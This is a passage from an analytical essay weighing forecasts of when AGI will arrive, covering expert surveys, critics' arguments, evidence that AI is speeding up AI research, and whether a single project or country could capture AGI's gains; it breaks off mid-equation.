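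Metaculus forecasts on the harder question, about the first "general AI system", followed a similar path. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. By February 2025 it was April 2030, but by October forecasters had pushed it later, to June 2033, with a 25% chance that the system would arrive after June 2045. The median was still 2033 in February 2026.

Archived copies of Metaculus from late July 2026 give different medians. One gives 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the general system, while another gives August 2028 and October 2032. Both dates for the general system, the harder milestone, are earlier than the February median. About 1,800 people had forecast on the weakly general question, but 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI, which could make their dates too early.

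Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can assemble a model car to arrive about ten years before the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect machines that can do every task. Both tests include some physical work, but "every task" is much broader, so the two dates are compatible.

### Abilities that current AI lacks

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought no company would yet employ an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, as it would an intern, though others in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents. He said agents were poor at using computers and at combining text with images. They also lacked *continual learning*, the ability to keep what they learn on one job and use it on the next, and they struggled with unfamiliar designs.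 Karpathy had just built nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and wrote most of it by hand because coding agents kept replacing his unusual choices with standard ones.

Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on experience with self-driving cars. A team can quickly build a demonstration that works 90% of the time, but going from 90% to 99% takes a great deal of work, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much again. He thought that several abilities were still missing and that each would take years, but he didn't think any of them was impossible.

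Karpathy's argument about coding looks weaker now. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites later figures from the companies. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. A workday of agent effort can include a lot of waste, so that ratio doesn't mean agents do 85% of the useful research. But companies are clearly giving AI work they would once have given to junior staff.

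METR's tests don't measure continual learning, because neither the human nor the model can draw on months of experience with the same colleagues and code. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that AI can do what a good employee does in the second year of a job. Companies may find a substitute for continual learning, such as giving models long written records of past work, but success on METR's tasks doesn't show that they have.

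### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the industry is wrong to rely on language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that planning requires a *world model*, an internal model of how actions change things. He left Meta in 2025 to build systems based on that idea.

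He often makes the point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet only the child can clear a table. LeCun concludes that training on more text won't enable language models to match the child.

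He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each step of an answer has an independent chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this second argument. A model that works for hours takes many thousands of steps, and models now succeed at a good share of tasks that take people a day or longer. They can do so because they can often recover from their errors. An agent runs its code, sees it fail and tries something else. LeCun's supporters can fairly reply that today's systems are no longer plain language models, since developers also train them by trial and error and connect them to tools. The claim about text prediction can then still hold, but it is less relevant to when AGI will arrive, because companies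 can keep adding other training methods and tools.

The argument about the physical world is much stronger, because the time-horizon data don't cover robots or household work. How much physical work delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined, since AI Impacts' definitions include it and the expert panel's doesn't.

Many researchers share LeCun's view that current methods are not enough. Playtech reports that in a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19.4% were confident that current methods would suffice. But 66% of the same group said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers, so people who think a breakthrough is necessary don't always expect AGI to arrive late. The need for a breakthrough does make the date harder to forecast, because nobody can predict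 from past trends when a new idea will come.

### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. As a result, language models invent facts and make mistakes no competent person would. Marcus expects larger models to reduce these errors without eliminating them. He favours combining neural networks with *symbolic* methods, which use explicit rules and records of facts, as a conventional database or algebra program does.

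The strongest evidence against him is that models' 80% time horizon has grown about as fast as their 50% horizon. But 80% success is a low standard for a surgeon or an accountant. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 3.1 hours. Extrapolating from those two points with METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's tasks can't confirm an estimate so far from the measured points, and a few badly specified tasks could distort it. Still, it shows how a model can do impressive work on day-long projects before it is dependable on short ones.

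Whether unpredictable errors delay AGI depends on how easily people can catch them. Programmers have automatic tests, so a model can easily try several times. In much of law, medicine and management, errors may go unnoticed for months, and checking the work can take as long as doing it. OpenAI's internal records show that in October its agents still failed about two-thirds of the time on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Marcus's prediction that scaling would soon stop producing useful gains looks wrong, but his argument that unpredictable errors will keep people involved has held up well outside programming.

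### Slower growth in compute

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI's long-term effects, accepts that recent progress is real but doubts that companies can keep paying for it. His argument depends on how much each kind of improvement costs. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and use extra computing time to think before they answer. Letting a model think 100 times as long raised its scores considerably, but a similar gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training.

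For a while this inefficiency hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning used little compute. If it takes 1% of a model's training budget, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total bill. A second hundredfold increase multiplies the bill by about 50, which even the richest company would struggle to afford. A period of very fast improvement could therefore end quite suddenly once the cheap increases run out. Letting models think for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because the company has to pay for the extra compute every time someone uses the model.

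Progress in 2026 showed no clear sign of such a slowdown. This is evidence against the view that the easy gains had already ended, but it is little evidence about what happens after they do. Ord's argument is compatible with fast progress in 2026. The best reply is that better methods could replace extra hardware. If the AI-driven acceleration that METR found at Anthropic continues, progress may depend less on how quickly the company can buy chips.

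### The case for several decades

Ege Erdil made a broader argument in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), which he wrote as a researcher at Epoch AI. He and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, thought full automation of remote work was more likely to come around 2045 than 2030. Both have since left Epoch to start a company that builds training environments for AI.

People who expect AGI in the 2030s or later think AI has gained its major abilities one at a time, each after a very large increase in compute. Game-playing came first, then fluent language, then step-by-step reasoning. To do remote work, AI still needs several more abilities, including long-term coherence and a practical understanding of images and video. People tend to underestimate how hard these are for AI because humans find them easy, an observation roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Compute can't keep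 growing as fast as it has for long once training runs use a noticeable share of the world's chips, electricity and investment.

Suppose AGI needs two more major abilities, and each takes a thousandfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, close to the rate Epoch has measured for the largest training runs, each increase takes about five years, for a total of ten. If growth falls to 50% a year, each increase takes 17 years, for a total of 34. The number of missing abilities and the thousandfold increase are both guesses, and changing either moves the date by many years.

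Erdil and Besiroglu also doubted that AI could overcome this limit by speeding up its own research, since a million automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments. Developments in 2026 have weakened this argument more than the rest of their case. AI's contribution to research at the leading companies is already large, and much larger than most people expected in early 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites cases in which AI systems produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did, or predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. Choosing better experiments wastes less chip time, which eases the shortage of chips but doesn't remove it.

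Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts about the rest of the economy are much harder to test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work: it is mostly digital, it has clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data and expertise about their own workflows. Few of those advantages apply to a hospital or a construction firm, so Erdil and Besiroglu could be badly wrong about what happens inside Anthropic and still be nearly right about when AI can do everyone else's job. But if AI research is automated far ahead of other work, the resulting systems might learn those other jobs quickly, in which case the rest of the economy would lag by only a few years.

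### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that forecasts of AGI focus on the wrong date. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change around them. The first step can happen very quickly in AI, but the last depends on how fast institutions change and has usually taken decades. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, and the "normal" technologies they compare it to include electricity and the internet.

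Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They cite, for example, a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to American hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed about two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite 2024 survey data in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

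Slow adoption could delay AGI itself as well as its effects. Some skills can be learned only through practice in real conditions, and companies can't let an unproven system practise on patients or in heavy traffic. Self-driving cars took many years to improve, partly because each expansion onto public roads had to wait for evidence that the previous one was safe. On this view, a laboratory can't produce a system that does nearly all professional work until many professions have adopted AI.

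Software is the best counterexample. Programming changed enormously in about a year, and AI companies reorganised their own research around agents without waiting for a new generation of managers. But software is an unusually favourable case, because the companies that built the tools were among their first users, no regulator had to approve the tools, and automatic tests caught many of the mistakes. The results of 2026 show that adoption can be very fast, but not that it will be in medicine, courts or public administration. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has probably held up better over the year than any of the technical objections.

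The expert panel's views lie between those of Narayanan and Kapoor and those of the AI Futures Project. Portfolio reports that its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, at least five times the 2024 level. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would resemble a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be greater still. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the share who chose the electricity level as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but the panel's experts expect an effect of that size by 2040, much sooner than electricity's slow spread through factories would suggest.

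## Why the forecasts differ and how well earlier ones did

Published AGI dates run from 2027 into the next century. Part of that gap comes from how researchers word their questions and combine the answers. The rest comes from disagreement about AI itself, especially whether it is now speeding up its own development. Earlier forecasts offer some help in choosing between early and late dates. Most groups expected AI to pass particular tests later than it did, but no forecast of AGI itself has come true yet, so nobody has a record of getting that date right.

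### Tasks and occupations

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116. The 69-year gap is illogical because occupations consist of tasks.

The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, notes that the occupation question came after a list of questions about specific jobs. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and truck drivers may find full automation harder to imagine. Alexander's own explanation is that most of these researchers worked on narrow problems, such as computer vision or robot arms, and had never thought hard about when full automation might arrive. They made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects.

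Another comparison supports him, because the form of the question moved the forecast date by two decades even though the definition was the same. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski shows the raw answers for high-level machine intelligence, the "every task" milestone. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063.

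A difference of 10 or 20 years between two surveys may therefore mean very little. Adamczewski also found that other writers have reported the task date far more often than the occupation date, so people who know only the headline have usually seen the earlier date.

### Fitting and averaging the answers

AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three points, such as the years they gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, used curves that pass exactly through every point, and took the median curve instead of the average.

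| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

AI Impacts used a type of curve with two adjustable numbers, which generally can't match three points. This can distort individual answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, using curves that matched the points exactly barely changed the overall result.

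The choice of average matters much more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When researchers were asked how long it would take for full automation of labour to have a 50% chance, their mean answer was about 784,000 years and their median was 70. AI Impacts instead averaged the probabilities for each year, but that method barely registers differences between very low probabilities. If one person says 10% and another lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%.

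Taking the median avoids the enormous numbers but makes the group look surer than it is. In Adamczewski's version, the 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for tasks under the old method. He has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. Since he has no strong argument for either method, 2047 and 2073 are both fair summaries of what AI researchers thought in 2023.

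### The error in the first panel report

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake. It first reported that its expert panel saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had actually asked the experts what *percentage of the panel* would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the closest match to reality. Their average answer was 23%.

That answer is an expected share of votes, so two people with very different beliefs about rapid progress could both give it. One might think rapid progress has a 23% chance and that the whole panel will recognise it if it happens. Another might think it has no chance, but expect 23% of the panel to call almost any progress rapid.

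Asking about votes made sense because the institute can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But correcting the report's wording can't fix the data. Some panellists probably misread the question as the report did and gave a probability, and nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

The panel's 2026 forecast of AGI is better founded because each panellist can give a probability to a single event, agreement by more than half of the panel.

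### Two surveys of the same milestones

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked 352 researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and found no general bias, with six milestones reached earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly forecast the history essay for 2023. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% confidence intervals, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*.

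AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast, eight of them outside the 90% intervals, and none came later. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The researchers also forecast that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019.

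Alexander suspects that researchers choose a reasonable-sounding number of years and give much the same answer whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date they predicted for a milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if they had just repeated the same number of years. A researcher who always says "six or seven years" will be right if asked seven years before the event but wrong if asked a few months before it, so some of the 2016 success may have been luck. The researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach first. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

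The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence no longer follow that pattern. Researchers expected it in 45 years when surveyed in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. They have been revising their forecasts in response to new systems, though the 2022 results suggest they do so late.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams over four months in 2022 and tried to change one another's minds. Its AGI question, as Hadshar describes it, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median AI expert gave 9%, 46% and 87% for the same years, but only five AI experts answered.

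The definition of AGI greatly affected these forecasts too. In a survey after the tournament, the institute defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, or to transform the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070. Linear interpolation between the tournament's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives Bostrom's AGI a chance of about 42% by 2070. More people answered the later survey, which could explain some of the difference. ChatGPT came out during that survey and should, if anything, have raised its figure.

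By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
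| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results make the superforecasters' 1% by 2030 look much too low. But across all the scored questions, superforecasters did about as well as experts in the relevant field, so the results don't show that they are poor forecasters in general. Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress.

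The institute also found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so it is hard to use the scores to decide whose view of the distant future is best. A simple rule that continued the current trend beat individual forecasters, and the median of everyone's answers was not clearly better than the rule. This modestly favours people who extend trends, but many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, for which such a rule works well.

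### Recent hits and misses

The expert panel has made similar mistakes more recently. In late 2025, its median expert forecast that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years early. The panel was too cautious, but by less than these percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solutions, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

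A much larger surprise may have come in November 2026. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have done so about 14 years before that date.

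Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found for that year's benchmark scores. Some confident forecasts of very early AGI have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

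Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can predict benchmark scores correctly and still expect AGI to arrive late because they think the tests reveal little about how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI regards disagreement on this point as a crucial difference between Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Mechanize, the company that Erdil and Besiroglu helped to found.

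### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its scenario gives dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. The project's forecasters judged that most of their descriptions of the AI industry were on schedule, while the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned compute.

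The misses went both ways:

- **Programming:** The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was due to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **The lead:** The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.
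- **Help with research:** AI sped up AI research much less than predicted. Lifland explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected a lower estimate of where that help had stood at the start.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after the paper's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

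The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, but published a spreadsheet of every grade. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent check from autumn 2025, was more favorable and found events running about a month behind the scenario, but it relied on the predictions that were easiest to verify.

*AI 2027* has described the industry's direction well, but its timing is much less reliable. By November 2026, whether progress was ahead of or behind the scenario depended heavily on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead. Time horizons suggest that progress is behind. At the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the best model will reach about 14 hours by then, which is roughly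 a year behind the scenario.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The November forecasts rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR compared how fast the company's models improved after October 2025 with their progress from March 2024 until then. Its measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. The Indian Express reports a new rate of 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. If AI accounts for 80% of it, as METR guessed, AI alone has raised the pace to

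1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old rate,

which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate.

That number depends heavily on how METR estimates the overall acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With the same 80% share, an overall figure of 1.4 would mean that AI had multiplied the pace by only 1.3, and 1.1 would mean that AI had almost no effect.

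Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal could look like a speed-up.

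Much of the evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from models the public can't use. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that results from released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration rose as it added newer models. In September its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including unreleased models. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

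Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI carries out, which in September reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of work AI leads is a poor guide to the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, but the slowest human step can still limit the overall pace.

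Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight. If the employees are even roughly right, something other than their effort, such as waiting for experiments to run, must be limiting the company's progress, because its models are improving only twice as fast.

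An acceleration must also sustain itself to produce the explosive growth in the November forecasts. People assisted by AI still do most of Anthropic's research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has no confidence in that conclusion. AI is clearly helping Anthropic's research, and probably a lot, but there is no good evidence that the research could continue without people.

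There is less evidence from other companies. Naam uses internal records from Google as well as OpenAI to argue that performance on real work is falling further behind METR's trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports shorter time horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies, but only by a factor of two or three, and finds no rapid growth in the gap. It estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check, whereas its author had expected a factor of four.

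On those estimates, a model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks could complete programming tasks of about 200 hours if the results are easy to check, but typical company tasks of only three to five hours. Both sides can therefore cite real results. AI research includes a lot of easily checked work, so AI may speed up that research considerably while remaining unreliable at other jobs. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against early dates for AGI than against early dates for an automated coder.

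### Evidence that would change the dates

Early dates would become more plausible if outside researchers found a similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google, especially if they could publish the data, or if AI's contribution kept rising through 2027 without faster growth in compute. If OpenAI's agents raised their success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks from 35% to more than 80% within a year, that would answer most of Naam's objection. One AI Futures Project forecaster would shorten his timelines if METR's trend clearly curved upwards, or if AI coding revenue looked likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers.

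Late dates would become more likely if the index for all companies fell back to its old rate while spending on chips kept growing. They would also become more likely if AI did nearly all AI research but the resulting models were still little better at law, management or teaching. That would suggest that skill at research doesn't carry over to other work as quickly as forecasts of early dates assume.

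Some tests have dates attached. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into something people could check and judged it unlikely to come true, so a miss should change few minds. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a better test. Suppose a reader thinks the early and late views equally likely, and that they give such a system a 60% and a 5% chance respectively by the end of 2027. If it arrives, the reader should raise the early view from 50% to

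0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

If it doesn't, the early view falls to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%.

A failure in 2027 would weaken the case for early AGI without refuting it, particularly if companies had deliberately slowed down.

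## The case that the gains stay with whoever builds AGI first

Foreign-policy experts disagree about how many countries and companies will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, but most expect the economic gains to go to a minority. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed about 350 of them between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46% expect only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI. The other 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so.

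Respondents moved a slider between those two outcomes, and the percentages are the shares who chose each side of the middle. Only 10% chose a point between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, so few were undecided. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest a technical reason for the split. One camp expects scaling laws to hold, meaning better AI will keep requiring larger models, more data and more compute, which only a few organisations can afford. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make frontier models small and cheap enough for many developers. This explanation is plausible, but it is Brandt and Segal's own, because the survey did not ask about scaling.

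Forecasts also varied by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to dominate, as did 53% of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32% of those aged 65 and over, who were the largest group. Excluding that group, the share was about 57%. The sample came from CFR's own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America.

In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, 68% of respondents expect AI's productivity gains to be concentrated. That figure combines the little over half who expect the gains to be concentrated among advanced economies with the roughly one in six who expect them to be concentrated among "a small number of private actors." Most advanced economies will probably never build AGI, so the 68% is weaker evidence than it seems that the gains will stay with the builder.

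More than 60% of respondents said that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% thought a major open-source release would spread that ability.

### Clusters and the governments that host them

AI skills are spreading around the world, but a few universities and companies do most of the advanced research. They tend to be near one another because engineers, investors and suppliers gain from being close to the best work. More powerful AI could strengthen these clusters, since the companies with the best models can use them first.

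Governments can keep a cluster at home by banning chip exports, claiming legal control over research, or making it harder for key staff to work abroad. They have a reason to do so, because the same AI can have both commercial and military uses, and no state can be sure how a rival would use it. Sharing would matter most when AGI is close, but it is also least likely then, because a government that thinks its companies are close to AGI has more to lose from a leak than one that thinks AGI is decades away.

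Under such restrictions, companies that can't sell abroad earn less and have less to spend on research, and the excluded countries have more reason to build their own systems. Research could also become less concentrated in one place if open-source projects and remote teams did more of it. Clustering is therefore good evidence that few countries will build AGI, but not that few will benefit from it.

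### The length of a lead and the speed of take-off

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a single builder could dominate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a *singleton*, one decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on the size of the leading project's head start. In Bostrom's historical examples of technology races, that head start ranged from a few months to a few years.

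If that take-off lasts a few weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will be going through it at once. A project that is only slightly behind can still lose badly if progress accelerates. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both projects improve at the same rate. If their capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

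Bostrom also thought a lead would be larger if ideas spread slowly, and smaller if governments regulated the winner or seized its gains. Governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming would probably want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. But they might miss a small, secret project, particularly if most of the necessary ideas were already public and the team only had to combine them.

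The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, thinks one project is very unlikely to outrun everyone else. Grace quotes him as recalling that he never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs, and that getting many details right mattered much more. He sees intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, so a project can't become vastly more intelligent by improving one thing. The rest of the world is also improving its software. A project can hide its discoveries to stop others from using them, but then it gives up the income from selling them.

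Progress since then only partly supports Hanson's view. Language models improved at programming, law and mathematics together as companies scaled up one general method, which is evidence against the idea that each skill needs its own long series of inventions. But several companies made these gains at nearly the same time, which fits Hanson's prediction of widely shared progress. In 2025 the best American developers were at most two months apart.

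Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, estimated in a reply to Grace's post that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. Small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because they earn more when more people use it.

One reader objected that a project would not have to outproduce the whole world if it could steal what others made or defeat the main armies. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the reverse. Both points seem fair, but they concern force more than economic growth.

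Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, tried to defend Bostrom's conclusion without assuming a take-off of days or weeks. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he argued against the view that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together through trade and copying. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He still thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

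### How one country could outgrow the rest

A large country could more plausibly become dominant than a small team could, because it starts with much more of the world's resources. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. RAND has since modelled a related possibility, which it calls a decisive economic advantage. Davidson sets aside military claims, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, made in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness.

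Davidson starts from how economies grow now. If two countries grow at the same steady percentage, the ratio of their sizes never changes. The US economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

AGI could change this by making it possible to turn output directly into more workers. A country spends some of its output on chips and robots, which produce more output, which pays for more chips and robots. Growth then becomes *superexponential*, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

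Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

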